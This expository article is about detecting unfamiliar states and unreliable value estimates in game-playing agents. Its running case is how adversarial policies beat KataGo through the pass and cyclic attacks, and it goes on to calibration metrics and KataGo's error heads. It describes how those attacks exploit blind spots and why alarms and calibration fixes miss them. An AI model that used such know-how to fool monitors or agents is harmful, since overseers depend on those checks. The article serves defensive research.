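# Detecting out-of-distribution states and value uncertainty in game-playing and reinforcement learning agents

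## What an alarm in a game-playing agent has to notice

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and rewarding it according to the outcomes of its actions. In board games the reward is the game's result, and some of the strongest Go and chess programs have learned almost entirely by playing against copies of themselves. Such an agent chooses moves and also estimates its chances of winning. That estimate can be badly wrong in a state (a board position, or a robot's pose) that training hardly covered, and the estimate itself may show no sign of the error. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to notice such states while the agent is running, early enough to respond. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that parks at the side of the road when it meets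 an unfamiliar situation.

Perhaps the clearest failure of this kind comes from Go. In 2022 researchers found a way to beat KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, with play that a beginner could beat. What an alarm would have had to detect depends on how programs like KataGo choose moves.

### How an AlphaZero-style agent picks a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, whose design KataGo follows. A single neural network takes in a position s and returns a policy and a value estimate, (p, v) = f(s). The policy p gives a probability for each possible move. The value estimate v predicts the final result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Where draws cannot happen, v converts directly into a win probability, so a value of 0.98 means a 99%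 chance of winning.

The agent does not simply play the move with the highest p. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every position x where the agent is to move it takes the continuation c with the largest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

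Here V(c) is the average value the search has found beneath c, S counts the positions already in the tree at and below a point, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term favours moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the search has hardly tried. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages along the path. The search effort spent on each move is measured in visits, and the agent then plays a move with many visits. Apart from finished games, every value in the tree comes from the same network. If the network misjudges a shape on the board, and the shape remains in every continuation the search examines, the error passes directly up to the root.

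Training closes the loop. The agent plays both sides of a game, and the network's weights θ then shift so as to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy towards π, the distribution over moves from the search, and the third keeps the weights small. So the value estimate is trained only on positions reached by two copies of the same player, using only the result of the game between them. If neither copy can exploit a weak shape, the side that has it keeps winning and the network learns that the shape is safe. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that training against the current version of oneself can lead to overfitting, and suggests drawing opponents from a store of past versions. That widens the range of opponents somewhat, but they are all still versions of the same player.

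### The running test case: an attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group that loses its last liberty is removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent cannot fill both.

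In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an agent, the adversary, to beat a frozen KataGo network, the victim. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games. When its search reached the victim's turn, it used the victim's network to choose the reply instead of assuming, as is usual, that the opponent would play like the adversary.

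The first attack found was the pass attack. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stones inside the much larger area that the victim controls. The victim, playing without search, eventually passes as if the game were over. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and under the computer rules used, the victim scores nothing for an area that still contains enemy stones. The team then patched KataGo so that it could no longer pass early and repeated the training. This produced the cyclic attack, which took about 14% of the computing used to train the victim.

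A game on the project's website, under *Game analysis*, shows the cyclic attack. KataGo plays Black, with the patch and 1,600 visits per move. White opens with odd, inferior moves, and by move 9 Black is clearly ahead. On move 20 White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board that is dead by normal standards, meaning that it cannot avoid capture. Elsewhere White stays near the edges and leaves the centre to Black. From move 74 White makes use of the "dead" group, slowly surrounding the black stones around it over more than a hundred moves. By then those black stones have joined into a closed ring, with White both inside and outside it. Until move 189 Black could have saved the ring with a straightforward move and won by a huge margin, but after that move the ring cannot be saved. Play continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

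Saving the ring doesn't take deep calculation. Black can connect it to another group or capture a few of the surrounding stones, as long as the player notices that the ring is in danger. Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert player, judged that even a person with a few months' experience might find the right moves, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, write that it is easy to tell novices how to defend. The adversary is a poor player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and after more than 2,300 public games on a Go server it was ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

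Against KataGo, however, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo was using the strongest network available at the time, unpatched, with 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays much better than the best humans at this setting. In typical games, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. People can carry out the attack too. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the same server.

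The network dates from 2022. Its successors have trained on cyclic positions, which stops the original adversary but not newly trained variants of it. On 25 August 2026, the KataGo project announced that its self-play would soon switch to transformers, a different kind of network. The switch alone is no reason to think the weakness is gone, because cyclic attacks also beat a professional-strength transformer Go agent built by Tseng and colleagues.

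### Tampered observations and real positions

Most earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents changed the observation, which is what the network receives, rather than the state, which is the actual situation. An observation perturbation might change a few pixels of a camera image without changing the road. A defender can then hope to find traces of the tampering, such as an image that no camera would produce or one that does not fit the previous image.

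An adversarial policy leaves no such traces. The opponent only places stones or passes, the network receives the true position, and every move is legal. Wang and colleagues contrast this with other researchers' study, which disrupted KataGo's play at low search by adding two stones to the board. The altered input implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move, an inconsistency that a checker might catch. The cyclic attack produces a consistent history because every move in it was actually played.

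Nasvytis and colleagues divide anomalies into sensory ones, which change the agent's observations, and semantic ones, which change how the environment moves from state to state. An adversarial policy fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The rules of Go stay the same, but the opponent is part of the victim's environment and responds to the victim's moves in ways that never occurred in self-play. An adversarial policy is therefore closer to a semantic anomaly. Since the observations are unaltered, one would look for it in how the game develops and how the network evaluates the position.

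### Unfamiliar, wrong, or somebody's doing

In the cyclic attack, the position is unusual, the value estimate is wrong, and an opponent has brought this about on purpose. Each of these can also happen alone, so an alarm for one may miss the others.

An opponent who places stones at random soon produces boards unlike those in self-play, without trying to exploit any weakness. Wang and colleagues tested such a player as a baseline against KataGo, and it did badly once KataGo searched with even four visits per move. A high value estimate is correct in these positions, so an alarm would be a nuisance.

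Ladders show that Go networks can make mistakes in familiar situations. A ladder is a chase in which one side keeps threatening capture and the other keeps extending by its only escaping move, so the pattern runs diagonally across the board until it hits the edge or a friendly stone. It is often the first tactic a beginner learns, and it comes up in ordinary games without anyone planning it. Go networks have still misjudged who wins the chase, sometimes even when searching thousands of positions per move. David Wu, KataGo's developer, fixed this only by adding a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's input.

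A deliberate attack can be harmless if the positions it creates are no longer new to the network. The original cyclic adversary lost all 50 games at 32 visits to a later KataGo network that had trained on cyclic positions.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish inputs that are unfamiliar to an image classifier from inputs it gets wrong. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and argue that a monitor should detect inputs outside that scope, whether or not they resemble the training data. In one of their examples, doubling the brightness of the test images lowers a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A perfect detector of brightened images would reject about four correct answers for every mistake it caught, and would miss every mistake on the normal images.

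Nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends, and this is especially true in Go. The game has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so almost any middle-game position is new if only an exact match counts as familiar. Whether a position is unfamiliar therefore depends on how similarity is measured. A position with a ring-shaped group is unusual under one measure but a normal crowded board under another.

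An alarm should mainly detect errors, because errors lose games. Errors are harder to label in Go than in image classification, where each picture has a right answer. If the network gives a position a 70% chance of winning and the game is lost, the estimate may still have been good. To show that a particular value was wrong, somebody has to work out the truth by other means, as Pelrine did when he found the last move at which the victim could still have won. Intent also matters, because accidental errors occur at a roughly stable rate, whereas an opponent who has found one error can exploit it in every game.

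### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers separate the uncertainty that more training data would remove, called epistemic, from the uncertainty that would remain, called aleatoric.

Whether a ring-shaped group can survive is an epistemic question for KataGo, because the position has a definite answer that a player with the right experience knows. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the later defence experiments, KataGo's developer explains that these groups are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well, and that what it learns from ordinary fights between large groups does not carry over well enough. According to Wang and colleagues, he suspects that information passing through the network goes round the ring without any sign of where it started, so the network counts the same liberties several times. This hypothesis would explain why the network overestimates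 the group's safety.

In an even position early in a game between two equal players, the uncertainty is aleatoric. The network gives each player about a 50% chance of winning, and another million training games would not change that estimate, because the result depends on choices that neither player has made yet. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty holds for actual players, although Go has no element of chance and every position has a fixed result under perfect play, so all the uncertainty is arguably epistemic in the end.

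The value estimate merges uncertainty inherent in the game with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the network has not learned. An estimate of 50% can come from an even position that the network evaluates well or from a position it cannot evaluate reliably. Epistemic uncertainty can also be present when the estimate is 99%, so an alarm needs another number to detect it.

### Scoring an alarm

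Whatever that number is, the program uses it as a detector score. It computes the score for each state, or for a stretch of the game, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a detector gives four misjudged positions the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five normal positions the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The true-positive rate is the share of misjudged positions that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal positions that do.

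| Threshold | Alarms among 4 misjudged positions | True-positive rate | Alarms among 5 normal positions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.45 | 3 | 75% | 2 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 100% | 3 | 60% |

Lowering the threshold catches more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the misjudged position scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

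A detector's AUROC depends on which cases the testers counted as bad. The benchmarks that Nasvytis and colleagues survey change the gravity in a simulation or add noise to the observations, and count the altered conditions as bad whether or not the agent copes with them. A high AUROC on such a benchmark is evidence that the detector can pick up change, but little evidence that it would pick up a wrong value estimate in a legal Go position.

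The figure also doesn't reflect how rare the bad cases are. In a game of 300 moves the agent makes 150 decisions, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces one or two false alarms per game. If one position in a thousand is misjudged and the detector catches 90% of these at the same false-positive rate, only about one alarm in twelve is genuine.

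## How well an engine's win probability matches results

The win probability is the candidate for an alarm that needs the least extra computation, because an AlphaZero-style engine already computes it at every move. A supervising program could apply less caution when the engine's estimate is 99% and more as it approaches 50%. This works only if the engine wins about 99 in 100 of the positions it rates at 99%, and if the same is true among the positions where an alarm would be useful.

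### Measuring the match

An engine is calibrated if, for every p, it wins a share p of the positions to which it gives a win probability of p. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes the general condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for all p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted outcome, Y is the actual outcome and P̂ is the confidence in the prediction.

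Hardly any two positions get exactly the same estimate, so testers sort the estimates into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%. A reliability diagram plots the share of wins in each bin against the average estimate there. A calibrated engine's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |w_b − p_b|.

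The sum runs over the bins. Bin b holds n_b of the N positions, w_b is the share of them that the engine wins, and p_b is the engine's average estimate for them. Suppose an engine wins 66% of 600 positions that it rates at 70%, and 91% of 400 positions that it rates at 90%. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.028. *VOLTA* (2026), a study of calibration in deep learning, credits work from 2017 with popularizing both tools for modern neural networks.

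The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. Each scores every forecast separately and then averages. With y = 1 for a win and y = 0 for a loss,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = average of −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)].

The unit of log loss is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one.

| Forecast of a win | Brier score if the engine loses | Log loss if the engine loses | Log loss if the engine wins |
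|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

The Brier score is almost the same for a failed forecast of 99% as for one of 99.9%, because it cannot exceed 1. Log loss has no upper limit, so it is better for finding misplaced certainty.

A low ECE alone doesn't show that an engine's win probabilities are useful. If half the positions in a test set are wins, an engine that predicts 50% for every position has an ECE of zero. Its log loss is 0.69, and its predictions can't be used to choose a move because they are the same for every position.

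### What the number is a probability of

AlphaZero's value estimate is trained only on self-play, so it predicts the results of the engine's own games. An estimate of 60% means roughly that the side in question would win 60% of the games if two copies of the engine played on from many positions that the network treats as similar to this one.

In *On the accuracy of winrates* (2018), a Go forum thread by moha, chut and others, Vance pointed out that playing out a single position rated at 60% 10,000 times need not give 6,000 wins. It may be unclear at first whether a large group will survive, but ten moves later it may be clear that the group dies every time. He suggested collecting 1,000 different positions rated at 60% and having the program play each of them out. About 600 wins would mean the estimates were good, and 800 would mean they were useful but too cautious. If the other side won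 600, something would be wrong.

The forecast changes with the players. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, displays its evaluations in pawns, and its documentation defines +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong copy. Nearly all the other games are draws, so the expected score, with a draw counting half, is about 75%. The chess site Lichess uses a much flatter curve for human games. The forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* quotes the formula

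Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c)) − 1),

where c is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of one pawn gives 59%, and it takes about three pawns to reach 75%. Some of the gap may come from units, since Stockfish has changed what it means by a pawn. Most of it probably reflects the fact that people fail to convert advantages that an engine would convert.

### How chess engines fit the number to games

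Stockfish's search produces a score in internal units, and a separate formula turns the score x into probabilities:

W(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − x) / b)), L(x) = W(−x), D(x) = 1 − W(x) − L(x).

The constant a is the score at which the engine wins half its games, and b sets how gradually the curve rises. Both vary with the amount of material left on the board. The displayed score is x / a, so +1.00 always means a 50% chance of winning.

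The developers fit a and b to games that Stockfish has played against itself. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces their note on a refit of 1 September 2026, which used 2,046,412 games and about 109 million positions. With 58 of the original 78 points of material left, the refit gives a ≈ 304 and b ≈ 61. An evaluation of 0.00 then means a 98.7% chance of a draw, +1.50 means a 92% chance of winning, and +2.00 means a 99.3% chance of winning.

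Before this refit, a was 385. Afterward, a position that Stockfish had displayed as +0.78 appeared as roughly +1.00, although the engine's play had not changed. An earlier refit in January 2026 had moved a only from 377 to 385, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026). The developers have to restore the match between score and results as the engine changes.

A win probability model that fits results well can still be wrong for a recognisable group of positions. In the forum thread *Stockfish 16 evals*, one user found that in many openings an evaluation of +1.00 corresponded to a win probability of about 58%, while +0.93 was closer to 50%. Ajedrecista replied that the developers had anchored the scale at move 32, so it didn't have to hold in the opening.

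Soon after Stockfish introduced the formula in 2020, users noticed that it gave White some chance of winning with only the two kings left on the board, a position neither side can win. syzygy (2020), in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, explained that the formula at that time used only the score and the move number, and that Stockfish had won and lost many test games after reaching a score of 0.00 late in the game. The probability was reasonable as an average over late positions scored 0.00, but wrong for this one.

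The 2020 formula was also least reliable for extreme forecasts, such as 99%, which an alarm would most depend on. In a note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), the developers reported that the formula matched the data closely, especially for win rates between 5% and 95%.

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, gets its probabilities directly from its network. Until July 2019 the network produced a single expected score. Newer networks give separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) illustrates the difference with two drawn games from an engine championship that an expected score near one half could not distinguish. In one, Lc0 put the probability of a draw below 50% up to move 50, while Stockfish had shown 0.0 since move 22. The other was a dead draw from early on.

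Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains that the engine converts the network's win, draw and loss probabilities into one value for its search, in the simplest case Q = W − L. Positions with very different chances of a draw can therefore get the same value. For example, a position with a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss gets Q = 0.114, and so does one with an 11.4% chance of a win and no chance of a loss. The three probabilities are also only the network's estimate of how uncertain the result is, so all three can be wrong if the network has misread the position.

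The Lc0 developers have done a lot to make these figures realistic. They correct the training data for deliberate blunders in self-play, which help the engine explore but distort the results it learns from. Version 0.30.0 also rescales the probabilities to suit particular players (Lc0, 2023). The user enters the players' ratings and the draw rate that the network predicts for the starting position, which was about 58% for the strong networks of the time. The rescaling lowers the chance of a draw for weaker players, because they make more mistakes, and shifts the chances towards the stronger player when the ratings differ. In an example from *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, setting the rating to 2800 reduced the draw rate throughout a game but left the overall shape of the curve much the same.

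### Evidence from familiar and solved positions

Forecasts can match results well when the test cases resemble the training data. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (2022) predicted the probability that a decision-making program would reach a chosen target, and measured an ECE of 0.013 in StarCraft 2. Stockfish's close match is similar evidence because its developers fit and check the formula on the engine's own games.

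Exactly solved positions are a harder test because the correct result does not depend on how well the engine plays. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where every legal position can be checked. The agent soon played perfectly, but its value estimates were still wrong in many positions. In some, it confidently predicted a loss where the correct result was a win. The study's cut-off for these cases was a squared error above 3.5. On a value scale from −1 to 1, this means that the network gave a won position a value below about −0.87. Perfect play in this game always ends in a draw, so a strong agent would rarely meet these positions in self-play, and the errors could persist because they did not affect its results.

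For Go, Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used endgame puzzles that a solver can solve exactly by splitting the board into independent local fights. They began with 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. KataGo, with a strong network and 100 visits, found a correct move in 73.6% of these problems. With 500 visits, it held on to the win in 90.8% of games against the solver, which started from a larger and easier set of positions.

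KataGo's win probabilities were wrong in two of the puzzles. In one, only a single move wins, so the correct figure is 100%, but KataGo's estimates for all the moves it considered stayed below 40% even after a long search. In the other, its estimates for losing moves stayed high, so the estimates did not distinguish winning moves from losing ones.

These estimates are badly wrong as statements about perfect play, but they may be roughly calibrated as forecasts of games between KataGo and itself, because an engine that cannot find the only winning move will often lose. Husna and Müller did not draw a reliability diagram, and they leave measuring win-rate errors for winning and losing moves to future work. The puzzles are also deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often KataGo makes such errors in ordinary endgames.

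### The victim's estimates in adversarial games

In the cyclic attack, the victim loses to a real opponent despite a high estimated win probability. Wang and colleagues recorded the win probabilities from both players' networks at each turn. The victim's estimate was above 99% for most of the game, then typically collapsed suddenly, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring-shaped group.

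An estimate that falls one move before the capture usually falls too late for the victim to avoid losing. The team's expert examined 25 games that the adversary had won against a victim with relatively little search, and found the last move at which the victim could still have won. On average, this came 6.4 moves before the capture, and 8.4 moves before it in 25 games against a victim searching 10 million visits per move.

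Wang and colleagues also plotted the victim's log loss over the course of the games, using KataGo with 4,096 visits, and compared it with a self-play baseline. In games the adversary won, the loss was above the baseline for most of the game and approached it only about 40 to 50 moves from the end. This is consistent with the victim's win probability collapsing just before the capture, since play can continue long after the ring is captured. The curve is useful for diagnosis but can't serve as an alarm during play, because computing the log loss requires the game's result.

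In some games the victim's estimated win probability swung wildly before it settled on a loss. One randomly selected game shows sudden swings between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, which is a repeated exchange of captures at one point on the board. The adversary's estimates moved much more slowly and were less confident. Unlike the log loss, these swings are visible during play.

The mismatch is starkest for the pass attack. In 250 games, the victim played without search, and its estimated win probability after its final move was always above 99.5%. It won three of the games, or 1.2%. Each of the 247 wrong forecasts has a log loss of at least 5.30 nats. The victim's predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

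The adversary's network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, and the adversary won 98.8%. So a neural network can be well calibrated on such positions if it has trained on them. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the victim's forecasts were so poor because these games differed greatly from its self-play games.

### How a calibrated engine can be certain and wrong

None of this implies that KataGo would fail an ordinary calibration test. Suppose that an engine rates 100,000 self-play positions at 99% and wins 99,000 of them, so that its calibration is perfect. Now add 50 adversarial positions that it also rates at 99%, and let it lose all of them. The observed rate becomes

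99,000 / 100,050 = 98.95%.

The calibration error in this bin is now 0.05 percentage points. The observed rate from 100,000 independent positions would have a standard error of 0.03 points, so a tester could easily dismiss the difference as noise. The average log loss rises from 0.056 to 0.058 nats. Yet the engine is wrong in all 50 new positions, which could all come from a single lost game.

Calibration is a property of a population of positions. An engine can win 99% of all the positions it rates at 99% and still be wrong about a particular position or subset of those positions. A reliability diagram drawn only from positions with endangered ring-shaped groups would reveal the miscalibration, but before the attack nobody had a reason to draw one. If an opponent steers every game into such positions, the relevant win rate is the one within that subset, however rare those positions are in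 self-play.

### Why one correction cannot fix it

The usual remedy for miscalibration is to leave the network alone and adjust its output. Temperature scaling does this with a single number T, chosen to minimise log loss on data that the network did not train on:

p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)), where z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A temperature above 1 pulls every forecast towards 50%, so with T = 2, 99% becomes 91%. This can help when a network is overconfident in all its forecasts. *A Confidence-Calibrated MOBA Game Winner Predictor* (2020) applied it to a network that predicted the winners of matches in the team video game *League of Legends*, and the log loss fell from 0.515 to 0.505.

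In the example with 100,050 positions, the best temperature is about 1.01, which lowers the forecast from 99% to 98.95% in both ordinary and adversarial positions. Adding more adversarial positions to the data does not solve the problem. If half the positions rated at 99% were adversarial and lost, the best correction would lower the forecast to about 50%. The engine would then be calibrated on the mixture, but it would rate every comfortable win at about 50%.

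Changing T cannot move a forecast across 50%, so the victim would remain the favourite in games it is about to lose. More flexible curves can do so, but they still assign the same corrected probability to any two positions with the same original estimate. If the curve always rises, it also preserves the order of the estimates, so an alarm that fires when the win probability falls below some threshold would have the same AUROC before and after the correction. The alarm would do badly on cyclic positions either way, because the victim's estimates there are among its highest.

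A useful correction needs additional information that distinguishes accurate value estimates from inaccurate ones. Stockfish's formula uses the material on the board, and Lc0's rescaling uses the players' ratings. These were obvious inputs to include, but the shape of a group in Go was not. The alternative is to give a network the whole position and let it learn where the value estimate tends to be wrong, which is the idea behind KataGo's error head.

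## KataGo's learned estimates of its own error

Since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021, KataGo's search has used extra network outputs that predict the error in the network's own value and score estimates. David Wu, KataGo's developer, added these error heads to make the program play better. They are also the closest thing KataGo has to a built-in warning that an evaluation may be wrong, because the predicted error can be high even when the win probability is 99%. Whether it would be high during a cyclic attack depends on which values were treated as correct in training.

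### Forecasts of the next few turns

The final result of a game is a noisy lesson about any one position in it, since so much can happen in between. KataGo therefore also trains its network on nearer targets. During self-play the program records the value that its search assigns to each position on the board. KataGo's documentation defines a short-term value target as a weighted average of these values from the current turn onwards:

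G(t) = (1 − λ) · [m(t) + λ · m(t+1) + λ² · m(t+2) + …].

Here m(t) is the search value at turn t, always from the same player's point of view, and λ sets how slowly the weights shrink. The network has three such targets, with horizons of about 6, 16 and 50 turns on a full-sized board and shorter ones on smaller boards. The shortest uses a λ of about 5/6, so the search value at the current turn has a weight of about 1/6, the next one about 5/36, and the first six together about two-thirds. KataGo has matching targets for the score, measured in points.

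Networks seem to train slightly faster with these targets and to predict the final result slightly better, although Wu has only partly retested this on newer networks. He describes the benefit as lower variance in exchange for more bias. A search value a few turns ahead is less noisy than the result of the game, but it can be wrong about who is winning.

### How the error heads learn

Let v(t) be the network's prediction of the 6-turn target. The value error head tries to predict

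(v(t) − G(t))²,

the squared gap between that prediction and what the search values turned out to be. If the network predicts 0.4 and the search values average 0.1, the right answer for the error head is 0.09. A second error head does the same for the score.

KataGo trains the error head to predict this squared gap. Squaring the prediction error would put fourth powers of the underlying values in the loss, giving extreme cases enormous influence. KataGo limits this by using the Huber loss, which grows quadratically for small misses and only linearly for large ones.

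Training also applies a stop-gradient to v(t), so it treats the value prediction as fixed when it adjusts the error head. Without this, the network could reduce its loss by shifting its value predictions until their errors matched the error head's output.

For any kind of position that the network can recognise, the output should settle near the average squared gap for that kind. If the gap is 0.1 in nine out of ten such positions and 1 in the tenth, the average squared gap is 0.109. The Huber loss may pull the output somewhat below this average when large gaps are rare, which would make the output less useful for detecting rare, large errors.

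Wu inspected positions by hand and reports that the predicted error behaves almost exactly as one would hope. It is low in calm positions, including many openings, where several moves are about equally good. It rises sharply when a fight breaks out and falls once the fight is settled. This is an informal observation about ordinary games, but it fits the training target, because a few more turns of search are most likely to change the evaluation when a fight is unresolved.

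KataGo's error head combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so a high output is not specifically a sign of unfamiliarity. A detector that used a low threshold on this output would flag positions in most interesting games of Go.

### Short-term error and the spread of final scores

KataGo has an older measure of uncertainty that is easy to confuse with the error heads. The network predicts how widely the final score might vary, and the analysis engine, which other programs use to query KataGo, reports this as a standard deviation. The documentation for KataGo's analysis engine lists both kinds of output:

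| Output | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| `rawStWrError` | Short-term error in the network's win probability, before any search |
| `rawStScoreError` | Short-term error in the network's score, before any search |
| `rawScoreSelfplayStdev` | Spread of final scores, from the network alone |
| `scoreStdev` | Spread of final scores, after search |
| `rawVarTimeLeft` | How long the game will go on before the winner is clear, in no particular unit |

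In the documentation's example, Black starts a game with two extra stones. After 500 visits, KataGo gives Black an 87% chance of winning and a lead of 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 24.0 points. According to the documentation, the search biases the standard deviation upward, but it would be large anyway because almost the whole game remains and even two copies of KataGo could finish it with very different scores. The short-term error could well be low in the same position, since little is likely to change in the next six turns.

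One advantage of using the predicted spread of final scores to detect a slow trap is that the prediction covers play through the end of the game. If ring-shaped groups had often died late in self-play, the network could in principle have learned to predict a wider spread long before the capture. An alarm based on the spread would have to compare it with what is normal at that stage of the game, since a wide spread on move 10 is little evidence of a trap.

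KataGo has made the short-term outputs available to users since one of the 1.12 releases, so anyone can log them during a game. Its *Releases* page describes them as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty about a position.

### Weighting playouts by predicted error

In a standard search, every playout (one pass down the tree) counts equally towards the average value of a move. KataGo counts a playout as less than one when its predicted error is high and as more than one when it is very low. It uses the same weights in the formula that decides where to search next. A small minimum error limits how much any single playout can count.

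The weighting is on by default. KataGo's example configuration file sets its exponent to 1.0 and its coefficient to 0.25. A rule that fits these settings and the description is

weight = 0.25 / (u + u₀),

where u is the predicted error, as a typical gap rather than a squared one, and u₀ is the minimum. With u₀ at 0.03, a figure chosen only for illustration, a calm position with u = 0.05 gets a weight of 3.1 and a fight with u = 0.5 gets 0.47.

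Wu released this together with another change, which makes the search explore more widely where the values of its playouts vary more. He estimates that the two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo stronger than the previous release ("75ish Elo" in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, posted under his forum name, lightvector, 2021). A 75-point lead corresponds to scoring about 61% against the weaker player. About 25 of those points could also have come from tuning the old exploration constant better, which leaves about 50 for the new methods. Wu adds in the release notes that perhaps half of the improvement would carry over to older or smaller networks, but he reports no test of this.

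These figures come from KataGo's developer, and they do not separate the effect of the error heads from that of the change to exploration. They suggest that the predicted errors contain information about ordinary positions, because weighting playouts by a useless number would be unlikely to help. They provide no evidence about positions that almost never occur in ordinary play.

### The optimistic policy

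KataGo's other use of the error heads is to define a surprise. For each position in the training data, it computes

z = (short-term outcome − short-term prediction) / √(predicted squared error + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. A z of 2 means that the player to move did better over the next few turns than the network had predicted, by twice the typical error. KataGo then trains a second policy head, the optimistic policy, on the same moves as the normal one but mainly on the positions where z is high. Each position gets the weight

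σ(3(z_value − 1.5)) + σ(3(z_score − 1.5)),

up to a maximum of 1, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Suppose the network predicted 0.2 and the outcome was 0.7. If the typical error was 0.2, z is 2.5 and the value term contributes 0.95. If the typical error was 0.5, z is 1 and the term contributes only 0.18, because an error of that size was expected.

The resulting policy favours moves that tend to lead to better results than the network predicted. KataGo uses it for both players during search, at full strength inside the tree and at a setting of 0.2 for the position on the board. Wu puts the gain at 40 to 90 Elo, depending on other settings, and says the mechanism is unknown. One of his guesses is that unexpectedly good results often come from a tactic the network missed, so the optimistic policy directs the search towards such tactics. Another is that the search wastes less effort on moves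 that only delay a loss, since players make those when they are about to lose. As of June 2023, KataGo did not use this policy to generate self-play games, because Wu was not sure what would happen if the bias fed back on itself.

The optimistic policy can learn only from unexpectedly good outcomes that occurred in self-play. If neither copy of KataGo ever captured the ring in a cyclic attack, the training data contain no example of the moves that lead to the capture. With such examples, the policy might help KataGo anticipate the attack, because the search also uses it on the opponent's turns, and the capture would be a much better result for the opponent than expected.

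### What a perfect error head would show in a cyclic attack

Take a victim whose short-term prediction is 0.98 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is a win probability of 99%. The search also returns 0.98 for the next n turns and then flips to −0.98 when the capture comes into view. The values after the flip have a total weight of λⁿ in the target, so

G = 0.98 − 1.96 · λⁿ,

and the squared gap is (1.96 · λⁿ)². With λ = 5/6 this gives:

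| Turns until the flip | Short-term target | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 1.29 |
| 1 | −0.65 | 2.67 |

Even a 6-turn error head that predicted the gap perfectly would output values near zero for most of the game, including 20 turns before the collapse. The trap takes much longer than 20 turns to build, from move 20 to move 189 in the game described earlier. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the victim's estimated win probability had passed 90% by move 9.

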